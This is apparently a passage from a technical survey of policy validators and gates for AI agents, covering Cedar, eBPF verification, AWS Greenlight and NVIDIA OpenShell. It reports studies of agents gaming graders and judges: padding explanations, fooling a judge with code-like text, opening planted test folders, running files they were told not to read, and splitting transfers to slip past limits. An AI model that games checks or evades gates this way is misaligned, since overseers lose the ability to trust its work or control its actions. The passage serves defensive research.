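The same approach can produce rules for a gate. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into rules in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for specifying who may do what. Cedar's tools check the syntax and look for contradictions and rules with no effect, while an LLM judge compares the rules' meaning with the original text. If either check finds a problem, the model tries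 again.

Mondl and colleagues used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in which an agent reads and updates medical records. An earlier study had written a safety policy of 88 rules for it and coded 23 of them by hand. They report that their Cedar rules cover substantially more of the policy, but they don't count how many of the 88 rules are covered. The comments in their policy files instead divide the policy into 56 clauses, and the Cedar rules refer to 17 of those.

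Mondl and colleagues' main evidence is the number of recorded runs the rules would have blocked. When the agent had only the benchmark's standard tools, the rules blocked all 89 ordinary runs in which it tried to change a record. They take this high rate as a sign of broad coverage, but a gate that refused all changes would score just as well, and they did not measure whether an agent could still do its job. Two of the rules that fired most often require the user to confirm a change first, which the recorded users presumably never had the chance to do.

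The comments also record mistakes that the developers found and fixed:

- One rule banned urgent orders altogether, although the policy allows them when the user asks for urgency.
- A rule on the purpose of access listed forbidden purposes, so it let through any purpose that was not on the list, such as "research" or "audit". The new version accepts only "patient care".
- A rule against overly broad searches listed particular sizes and therefore missed others, such as 75 or 1,000 records. The new version blocks any search for more than 50.

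The published rules still contain at least one conflict. When an agent orders a test or a referral, one rule forbids the priority "stat" (meaning immediately) unless the user asked for urgency. Another rule, which a language model copied from the earlier study's code, forbids every priority except "stat". An agent placing a routine order therefore breaks a rule whether it enters "routine" or "stat", and can comply only by leaving the priority blank. Cedar's search for contradictions does not catch this, because urgent orders can satisfy both rules.

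The rules also depend on facts that other code supplies. For example, before the agent prescribes a drug, the user must confirm that they have reviewed the patient's allergies. The Cedar rule reads a true-or-false value, which a separate program sets by searching the user's messages for patterns that include "checked", "reviewed" and "none", so an answer to a different question may count as confirmation.

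### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the validator that guards the account, it includes the rule, the world model, the checking program, the gate, and the compiler and operating system they depend on. The agent is outside it because the validator rejects the agent's bad plans, but a mistake in the trusted computing base can let one through. This is why Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small.

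Linux has a long record of problems in this kind of checking software. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the operating system's kernel, for example to monitor network traffic. Because a faulty program there could compromise the whole machine, the eBPF verifier goes through each program's possible paths before it may run and over-approximates what each instruction can do. This is much the same job as checking a script written by an agent.

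Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected 2,766 security flaws in eBPF, mostly from the commits that fixed them. The verifier accounted for 520. They examined a sample in detail, including 114 flaws in the verifier:

| Type of flaw in the verifier | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning about the range of a number | 30 |
| Wrong reasoning about what a memory address refers to | 29 |
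| Errors in merging, skipping or rewriting parts of the analysis | 21 |
| Other programming errors | 20 |
| Wrong description of what a kernel function does | 14 |

These categories don't separate flaws that make the verifier accept an unsafe program from those that make it reject a safe one or crash. The last row covers errors in the world model, like the missing bank fee. The first two rows cover errors in the reasoning, which make up just over half of the sample.

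About two-thirds of the flaws (1,851) were in the runtime, which executes approved programs and the kernel functions they call. Another 222 were in the compiler that translates a program into machine code after the verifier approves it. Even a perfect verifier would not remove these flaws. Similarly, an approved refund can go wrong if the refund tool has a bug.

A proof that the verifier is sound would rule out many of its 520 flaws, but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had comprehensively investigated whether its guarantees hold. The verifier has many features, and its code changes a lot with every kernel release. Researchers have instead proved parts of it. For instance, the verifier tracks each bit of a number as 0, 1 or unknown, and must work out which bits remain known after multiplying two such numbers. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization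 in Rocq* (2026) describes a new routine for this, which its developers formalized in a proof assistant. The routine has been part of Linux since version 6.18.

### Bugs in a proof checker

The verifier's over-approximation also rejects safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into a space of 800 bytes. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends no later than

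u + (800 − u) = 800

The verifier does not keep track of the fact that both numbers depend on u. It records only that the start and the length each lie between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the second record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

A research system called BCF lets the user supply the missing proof. When a check fails, the kernel produces the formula P ∧ ¬C, where P describes the path through the program and C is the safety condition. An SMT solver outside the kernel then tries to prove that this formula can never be true. The kernel's own proof checker then checks the proof, which has 33 steps for the two records. This is proof-carrying code, so the only new part of the trusted computing base is a checker of about 5,000 lines.

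Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker, which fall into three kinds:

- Some rules for rewriting formulas were mathematically wrong.
- For some kinds of proof step, the checker read the step and accepted its conclusion without checking it. One of the 33 steps in the example is of this kind.
- Missing checks and other programming errors let the checker access memory it should not have touched.

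A forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program, so the checker was incorrect despite its small size.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with machine-checked proofs. They first wrote it as a short mathematical program in Lean and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula cannot be satisfied. They then wrote a version in a subset of C and proved that it behaves like the Lean program, handles memory correctly, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. On 1,891 test proofs, Keel accepted every proof that BCF's checker accepted and 16 more valid ones. It rejected the forgeries and ran 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker.

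Keel still has a trusted computing base, which includes the C compiler, the tool that prints the C code, the definitions of how C and computer arithmetic work, and the descriptions of the kernel functions that Keel calls. It also includes the eBPF verifier, which writes the formula P ∧ ¬C. If the verifier writes the wrong formula, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong claim, giving the same false assurance as when a person writes the wrong rule.

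### Proofs and random tests for Cedar

Cedar's developers at Amazon combined proof with testing. They wrote a simple version of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, including that it refuses any request that no rule permits and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. Customers run a separate, faster program written in Rust, which the proofs don't cover. The developers use differential testing to check that the two programs agree. They generate huge numbers of random policies and requests, run them through both programs, and investigate every difference in the results.

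Craig Disselkoen and colleagues reported in 2024 that work on the proofs had uncovered four bugs, all in the component that checks policies for errors before use. Differential testing and other random tests found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. A proof covers every possible input but only for the simple version, while random tests run the real program on a sample of inputs. Differential testing also misses any mistake that both versions share. Neither method checks whether a particular policy is sensible, so Cedar will enforce the two conflicting rules about priority exactly as written.

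Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich published a formally verified plan validator in 2018. They defined the meaning of part of PDDL in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proved that their program judges plans according to that definition. For that part of the language, it does the same job as VAL, but trust in it rests on a proof rather than years of use. The proof takes the PDDL file as given, so it doesn't protect against errors in the file, such as a road that doesn't exist.

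## Experiments on models that satisfy the checker but not its purpose

By definition, a validator that is sound for a rule rejects every plan that breaks that rule, however capable the agent that wrote the plan. An agent can therefore take an unwanted action only if the rule doesn't cover everything it was meant to prevent, the validator is not sound, or the action is never checked.

For example, suppose an agent manages an office calendar, and any meeting longer than an hour needs a manager's approval because long meetings waste time.

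- **Narrow rule:** The agent books two one-hour meetings back to back. Each obeys the rule, but people still sit there for two hours.
- **Unsound checker:** The checker reads a meeting's length from its title, so it passes a three-hour meeting called "Quick 30-minute chat".
- **Missed action:** The gate covers only the calendar tool, and the agent invites everyone by email.

A gap in the world model, such as the missing bank fee, has the same effect as a gap in the rule. Researchers call satisfying the checker but not its purpose specification gaming, or reward hacking when the checker's verdict serves as a score. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. The customer-service agent that invented a name to pass an identity search may only have been trying to finish its task.

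### How training selects for a checker's errors

Developers train most open reasoning models partly on the verdicts of checkers. The model writes several answers to one problem, a program passes or fails each, and training makes the passing answers more likely. If rᵢ is 1 when answer i passes and 0 when it fails, a common method called GRPO gives the answer the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

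The answer becomes more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula contains only the checker's verdicts, so a wrong answer that passes gets the same reinforcement as a right one.

Flaws in the checker matter most on problems the model can't yet solve. If the checker passes one wrong answer out of eight on a hard problem and rejects the other seven, that answer gets 4.6 times the weight of a passing answer on an easy problem where six of eight pass.

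Random errors are much less harmful than errors that a model can learn to cause, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. Suppose a checker passes wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and fails right ones with probability ρ⁻, whatever the answers look like. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

As long as J is positive, the model should learn more slowly but in the right direction. In one study, a model trained with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when all the verdicts were right. Another model collapsed with only 30% reversed. In a different study, the checker wrongly passed any answer containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and 0.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under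 a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

### A correct verifier with a weak rule

If a checker's rule is weak, a model can satisfy it without serving its purpose and without tricking the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier review which held that exact checkers effectively eliminate reward hacking because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker, but that reasoning doesn't cover weak rules. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs that pass Dafny, the verifier that Soteria uses. The model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1.

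Some of the programs did almost nothing. One task called for an algorithm to solve a packing problem, but the formal specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model's program returned zero, and Dafny correctly accepted it. In another task, the specification contained a formula for the answer, and the program simply used that formula.

Tan examined the outputs for only five tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from such programs. A language model then filtered out tasks with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications, which left 1,149 of 2,334. Training on the remaining tasks was much harder, and the reward peaked at 0.247 before falling to 0.097. A larger model that could make four attempts and read Dafny's error messages did better, verifying 5.4% of tasks before training and 31.1% after. The thesis's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to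 31.1%, but the 9.7% comes from the smaller model.

The problem is worse when the model also writes the specification, since it can write one that is always true. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for such specifications, or for outputs that add assumptions or alter the program under test.

### Comparing flawed checkers with an exact one

Measuring how far a checker's score has drifted from the true score is usually hard, because nobody knows the true score of every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true score. The task uses gates that allow or block an agent's tool calls based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. These features have 124,416 combinations, few enough to check them all. The model must explain a gate's decision by naming the features that caused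 it.

Suppose a gate blocks a call because the data is secret and the destination is outside the company. These two features determine the decision whatever the other eight are, so an explanation that lists only these two gets full marks. An explanation that lists all ten also includes enough to determine the decision, but its exact score is lower because the other eight are irrelevant.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact score and on flawed versions of it. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

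| Checker used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Tests only whether the named features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Tests only whether the answer says "allow" or "block" correctly | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
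| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge identifies the named features | 0.865 |

The checkers in the second and third rows are "optimistic": they tend to score explanations higher than they deserve. The model learned to exploit this by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. In one run, the number of features it named rose from about five to nearly nine.

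Random misreadings of 15% or more did about as much damage as optimism, but optimistic checkers are harder to notice. With 15% misreadings, the flawed checker's own score ended between 0.35 and 0.52, which would warn a developer that something was wrong. With the optimistic checker in the table's second row, that score ended at 0.99 or above.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The checker that looked only at the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. They found that a checker's error rate, the direction of its bias and a short pilot run together predicted what kind of failure would follow.

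The researchers could not predict how far the true score would fall. In ten further runs with different software and models, the checker in the second row always lowered the true score relative to exact training, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the several explanations they tested accounted for the difference. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, and their models explained a gate's decisions instead of trying to get actions through it.

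### The exploit in Gaia2's verifier

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, is closer to a real gate because its verifier examines an agent's actions. The agent uses a simulated phone to do errands such as sending messages and booking cabs. The verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of correct actions. It requires an exact match for details like an email's identifier and uses an LLM judge for free text.

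*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that this verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, and that 99% of the runs it passed were correct, compared with 53% of those passed by an LLM judge alone.

An agent trained with an early version of the checker as its reward learned to exploit it on search tasks. The only action expected in these tasks is a message giving the user the answer, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like text, which caused the judge to pass wrong answers. In later experiments, an added check on the message's style stopped this.

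The weakness was in the LLM judge, not the exact comparisons. A validator that combines the two is unsound wherever the result depends on the judge. High accuracy on ordinary runs is also weak evidence that a validator is sound, because a model trained against a checker produces outputs that ordinary runs don't contain. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of outputs.

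### Which flaw a model learns first

A checker may have many flaws, but a model can learn to exploit only the ones it happens to find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose a way to predict which flaw a model will exploit first. For each type of empty answer that might fool an LLM judge, they multiply how often the untrained model produces it by how often the judge accepts it. They call the product "exposure".

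Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them follow a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, about three empty answers per step earn a reward. A second pattern that the judge accepts 95% of the time but that appears in only 0.2% of answers earns a reward about once every two steps, so the model should learn the first pattern sooner.

They tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure appeared first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first pattern in six of them, and the model's tendencies alone in only two. All 12 runs used hard problems, which is consistent with the GRPO formula.

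Exposure did not predict what happened later. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually became more common than the first one, so fixing the first flaw may not be enough.

The experiment also made exploitation more likely than normal. The original model produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples that included them. Without these examples, the model learned no exploits in 300 training steps. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find exploits unaided, but this study doesn't show that.

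A checker that is sound for a property never accepts a violation of it, however many attempts the model makes. But if the checker's rule is too narrow to cover an unwanted behaviour, the checker accepts that behaviour every time.

### How many graders can agents fool?

Tests of finished models use similar programs to decide whether an agent has completed a task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to look for ways to pass without doing the work, but did not show them the graders' code.

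The models found exploits in 409 of the tasks (22%). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks (53%). An LLM judge decided which passing runs were exploits. People checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no mistakes.

Many exploits produced output that passed the grader's checks without doing the task as intended. One task required a script that copies a disk image. An agent's script instead gave the original file a second name, which passed because the grader found a file with the right name and contents. Another task required a script that diagnoses disks from their readings, but the agent's script inferred the diagnoses from the file names. Tasks often had several independent flaws, so fixing one left others open.

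The 22% is the share of tasks where at least one deliberate attempt to cheat succeeded. It measures how weak the graders are, not how often an agent would cheat in normal use.

### Models that nobody asked to cheat

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured what agents do without such a request. They added a folder with the solution and the grader's tests to each of 89 tasks, and a monitor recorded whether the agent opened them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did so.

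| Model | No warning | General warning against shortcuts | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The first column probably overstates how often the models knowingly cheated. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should keep out, but its published text only explains what the files are for. In one run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. On the other hand, the monitor misses any shortcuts that weren't planted.

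The last column is more troubling because the instruction is explicit. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read a folder's contents, so it ran the files instead, reasoning that this might be allowed. The rule was again too narrow, since it mentioned reading but not running. A file permission that blocked all access to the folder would have prevented both, and unlike a prompt, it would work even if the model didn't follow instructions.

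Other tests give very different rates. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 older models long tasks with natural shortcuts, such as reporting made-up results for a program the agent never ran. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its design and initial training but not its later training, had a rate of 0.6%. This fits the idea that training on checkers' verdicts encourages exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

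At the other extreme, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) judged 57.1% of runs by seven agents in *BAITBENCH* to be reward hacking. The agents had to build a model that predicts well on a public test set, and the data contained shortcuts that worked only on that set. In half the runs, the prompt asked only for a high public score, so using a shortcut arguably followed the instructions. In the other half, the prompt warned against such shortcuts, and the rate was 54.0%, only 6.2 points lower than without the warning.

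*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in evaluation, warns against pooling such rates. Roth and colleagues' comparison supports this by showing that the rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model. They ran four of their models on two more benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in one, where the tests contradict the task and a model can pass only by cheating, and on at most 2% in the other.

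### Finding flaws before the model does

Developers can search for a checker's flaws themselves by fuzzing it, which means feeding it many generated inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed deliberately flawed checkers for mathematics answers, tool calls and code. These checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong inputs respectively. Stricter versions accepted none of the same wrong inputs.

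The tool-call results are the most relevant to gates. Each row adds a check to those above it.

| Check added | Wrong tool calls still accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87% |
| Tool name is right | 75% |
| Argument values are right | 37% |
| No extra fields | 25% |
| No duplicate fields | 12% |
| Nothing surrounds the call | 0% |

The exact percentages depend on the mix of errors that Ray generated, and the zero applies only to those errors. Still, a gate that checks only whether a call has the right fields would let most of these errors through.

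Fuzzing results should also include how many correct inputs the checker accepts. In the same study, an existing validator rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so it might have rejected correct calls too. Two existing mathematics checkers are easier to compare because both accepted all 40 correct answers. One also accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, while the other accepted none. The stricter checker therefore showed no disadvantage on these inputs, although Ray presents the result as an example of the drawbacks of strictness.

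### Repairing graders with weaker models

Zeng and colleagues automated both the search for exploits and the repair of graders. They first moved each grader into a separate environment that receives only the agent's finished files, so that the agent can't alter the grader directly. One copy of a model then reads the grader's code and looks for an exploit, and another copy repairs the grader. Before accepting a repair, the system checks that known honest solutions still pass and that a fresh agent can still solve the task. The cycle runs for up to 15 rounds.

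A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked them. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded. The three attack rows cover attempts in which the model was told to cheat.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate environment | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
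| Attack with a list of known exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attack with the grader's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Honest attempt at the task | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Separation meets part of Anderson's condition that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, and it stopped most attacks that relied on known exploits. It did almost nothing against an attacker who had read the code. The repairs helped against that attacker, but nearly two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded. The success rate was still falling in the last rounds, so more repair might lower it further. A sound checker would have to hold even against an agent that knows all of its code, and repeated repair doesn't prove that it would.

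When the repairs were not tested against honest solutions, Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71.2%, because some repairs also blocked legitimate work.

Simpler measures can be enough when agents aren't trying to break the grader. In Thaman's tests, measures such as restricting file access cut the exploit rate by 88%, or 5.7 percentage points, without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

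### From graders to gates

Most of this evidence is about graders, which score finished work, and not about gates, which determine whether an action may run. Success can take many forms, so recognising it, as a grader must, is often harder to do soundly than detecting violations of stated rules, which is all a gate has to do. The script that gave a disk image a second name got past a grader, but it might not have broken any rule that a gate would enforce. The exploit rates above therefore don't measure how often agents get forbidden actions past a gate.

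Rules that are too narrow can also let an AI agent's harmful actions through. *NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into gates and tests them with two models on AgentDojo's prompt injection attacks. A malicious action ran and counted as a successful attack in only three cases, all on travel tasks. In two of them, the formal rule was weaker than the policy's wording and allowed the same injected calendar event. In the third, the agent emailed passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the policy did not forbid. The benchmark's score also left out some harm, including payments that attackers redirected to payees already known to the user.

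An agent can also find a gap in a rule without an attacker. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that blocked an agent's transfer of 2,000. In a version of the test without the block, the agent instead made two transfers of 1,000, which also violated the policy. As in the earlier account example, only a gate that tracks the total would catch the split transfers.

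Many of the gates described earlier also have the flaws of LLM judges, because they rely on a language model for some facts, such as whether the customer agreed to a change. An agent that controls the text that model reads can influence the verdict, as happened in Gaia2.

Agents can also bypass a gate entirely, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

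An agent that keeps revising a rejected plan until a version passes can end up with a bad plan that the checker wrongly accepts, even if nobody trains the agent on the checker's verdicts. If an unsound checker has a 2% chance of passing each new version of a bad plan, the chance that it passes at least one of 15 versions is 26% (1 − 0.98¹⁵), compared with zero for a sound checker.

Agents persist after a refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026) found that coding agents in a restricted environment hit at least one block in a third of runs. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 refusals. These counts don't show whether the agents were looking for a way around the block or repeating the same request.

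*LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a formally verified gate, found that agents often simply repeated blocked actions. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When the gate explained its refusals, blocked calls across five models fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents later completed legitimately rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Explanations seem to help honest agents, but they could also help an agent find gaps in an unsound checker or a narrow rule.

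If developers reward an agent in training for getting its actions approved, the validator serves as a grader, and the findings on training apply directly. The agent could then learn to exploit any gap between the validator's rules and their purpose, and its rising approval rate would make it look safer.

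## Validators in commercial use

Some of the most heavily used commercial validators check permissions in cloud computing. They predate AI agents, and several new products for agents reuse their methods. Customers of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) write access policies, which are rules about who may read, change or delete what. AWS grants a request only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it.

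This gate enforces the policy as written, but the policy may allow more than its author intended. AWS therefore also analyses policies before any request arrives.

### Could any request break the limit?

Suppose a company wants to keep contractors from reading files in any folder called "payroll". Its policy has two rules:

- Allow staff and contractors to read files whose path starts with `reports/`.
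- Deny contractors any file whose path starts with `reports/payroll/`.

To check the policy, a program turns the rules and the limit into statements about a read request r:

```
allow(r) = path starts with "reports/"
deny(r)  = user is a contractor ∧ path starts with "reports/payroll/"
bad(r)   = user is a contractor ∧ path contains "/payroll/"
```

It then asks an SMT solver whether any request satisfies

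allow(r) ∧ ¬deny(r) ∧ bad(r)

The solver finds a case in which a contractor reads `reports/2026/payroll/may.csv`. Someone who had tested the policy only on `reports/payroll/may.csv` would have seen the request refused and concluded that the policy worked.

If the company changes the second rule to deny contractors any path containing "/payroll/", deny(r) becomes the same statement as bad(r). The formula then requires that statement to be both true and false, so no request can satisfy it, which proves that the limit holds for every path.

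*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two AWS services that use this kind of reasoning. IAM Access Analyzer determines who can reach a customer's resources, and S3 Block Public Access checks whether a storage folder is open to the internet. Block Public Access needs no specification from the customer, because AWS wrote one definition of "public" for everyone. Access Analyzer can also test whether a revised policy allows anything that the old one did not. Progent uses Z3 to run the same check on an agent's permissions.

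Access Analyzer's simpler checks examine only how a policy is written and don't test who gets access. For example, AWS lists an error for including an account number in a resource's name when the service doesn't support one.

Even the solver's proof covers only the information in a request. AWS explains on its security blog that access policies can depend on details such as the encryption method, but not on a file's contents or size. If a clerk copies the payroll into `reports/summary.csv`, contractors can read it, even though the proof is still correct.

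### Why Cedar leaves things out

Rice's theorem applies to policies written in an ordinary programming language, so a solver can't always answer questions about their behavior. AWS designed its policy language Cedar to make these questions decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always answer them correctly in finite time.

Joseph Cutler and colleagues described Cedar's design in 2024. Cedar has no loops, and a rule cannot go through a list item by item. A rule can compare numbers, match text against a simple pattern, and check whether a set contains something or a user belongs to a group.

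Group membership is the hardest of these to analyse, because groups can contain other groups to any depth. But a Cedar rule can refer to only a fixed number of users, groups and resources, so the translation into logic needs facts about only those, such as "if Ann is in Payroll and Payroll is in Finance, then Ann is in Finance". This produces a finite formula of a kind that solvers can decide.

The drawback is that Cedar can't express some useful rules. For example, it can't add up a list of today's refunds to check that they total less than 200. Another program has to supply the total as a single number, and the proof then depends on that program being correct. The proof also depends on Cedar's own software being correct, and proofs and random tests have found 25 bugs in it.

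### Four products for agents

AWS, NVIDIA and Google now sell or give away software that checks an AI agent's calls before they run. The products differ in what they prove in advance and what they check only as each call arrives.

| Product | Proved in advance | Checked at each call | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore policy (AWS) | Basic faults, such as a rule that can never apply | Tool, user and arguments | Earlier calls |
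| Greenlight (AWS, preview) | No permitted sequence of calls breaks a stated limit | Tool, arguments and earlier steps | Whether tools report truthfully; other gateways |
| OpenShell (NVIDIA) | Modelled permissions stay within a boundary | Program, destination, method and path | Earlier requests |
| Semantic governance (Google, preview) | Nothing | An LLM's opinion of the call | Traffic outside the gateway |

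### AWS AgentCore and Greenlight

AWS announced AgentCore policy in December 2025. It puts a Cedar policy at a gateway between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) describes the controls as deterministic and outside the agent's code. According to S&P Global (2026), customers can write rules in ordinary language, and the service translates them into Cedar.

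A rule might allow refunds of up to $75. The gateway compares the amount in each call with that limit, so a persuasive customer can't change the result. But the agent can still issue two $60 refunds on the same order, because the policy doesn't track earlier refunds. Sistla and colleagues criticise Cedar and OpenShell for the same limitation.

Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on December 1, 2026, also analyses sequences of calls. Pogorelec describes how it works:

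1. The team chooses which tools and network addresses the agent may use, and Greenlight blocks all others.
2. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and logs.
3. Automated reasoning looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked, and decides whether to accept it.
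5. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent checks every tool call against the approved rules.

The third step can find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, as Millward (2026) also reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. For example, if an agent is allowed to read customer records and email outside addresses, the solver can find the sequence "read a record, then email it". The team can then add a rule that blocks outside email once the agent has read a record.

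In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the industry analyst Frank Dickson describes the proof's assumptions, as AWS documents them. The proof assumes that each tool correctly reports what it did, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the agent can open a stranger's account without breaking a rule. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. Some questions get no answer. The proof also covers only the gateway that the team names and doesn't check whether the agent can reach another, so it can't establish Anderson's condition that the check runs every time.

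Dickson points out that the proof also cannot show that the rules are the right ones. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, notes that finance staff can set a limit on refunds, but a person must interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), AWS argues that proofs remove the need for repeated testing. This is true only for the question of whether the rules imply the limit. Testing is still needed to check whether the tools report correctly and whether the agent can do its job under the rules.

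*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman, who argued for Greenlight by calculating that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. This is roughly right if errors are independent and any error ruins the run. But Greenlight can stop only errors that break a written rule. If half the errors are of other kinds, such as booking the wrong flight within the budget, the chance of success rises only to 61%, even if the agent recovers from every blocked call.

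Greenlight also doesn't yet support multi-agent systems, although AWS plans to add this. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook, an automated-reasoning specialist at AWS, presents proofs about such systems as a way to earn the trust of people who might let an agent move their money.

### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. A supervisor outside the agent's process checks outgoing requests. When the supervisor can read the web traffic, it can let the agent read from a service but not write to it, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*.

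An agent that works for days will keep needing new permissions, and people may approve them carelessly. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, proposes using formal methods to check changes to an agent's permissions, and cites AWS's work on access policies as a precedent. In May 2026, an OpenShell developer, zredlined (2026), described how this would work. When the sandbox blocks a request, the agent can propose a narrow change to the policy. A prover analyses what the change would add. If the prover finds no new risk of the kinds it looks for, the gateway approves the change in about a second. Otherwise, a person reviews the evidence and decides.

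In a developer article, NVIDIA says that users have final approval over an agent's proposals. In this arrangement, users decide only on the proposals that the prover flags, so they may never see a risk that is missing from the prover's model.

A prototype called *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* compares each proposed policy with a fixed maximum that the security team has approved. It asks Z3 whether there is an action x for which

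candidate_allows(x) ∧ ¬maximum_allows(x)

An action consists of a program, a host, a port, a network layer, a method and a path. The validator looks for an action that the candidate allows but the maximum does not. If there is none, the candidate is within the maximum. However many small changes the agent proposes, their total can't exceed the maximum.

The prover's answer depends on how well its model describes what each permission allows. Suppose the maximum lets an agent read from the code-hosting site GitHub but not write to it, and the agent proposes allowing the program `git` to connect to github.com. The supervisor can block web requests that write, such as POST, but those rules don't apply to `git`, which uses its own protocol inside an encrypted connection. `git` can therefore upload code if the agent's credentials allow writing. A prover that models only web methods would pass the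 proposal, while one that treats the connection as allowing anything `git` can do would reject it.

The prototype could not model several features, including deny rules and limits on individual tools. When a policy used one of these features, the prototype reported the policy as unsupported instead of passing it. This is the right default for a sound check, although it sends more proposals to people.

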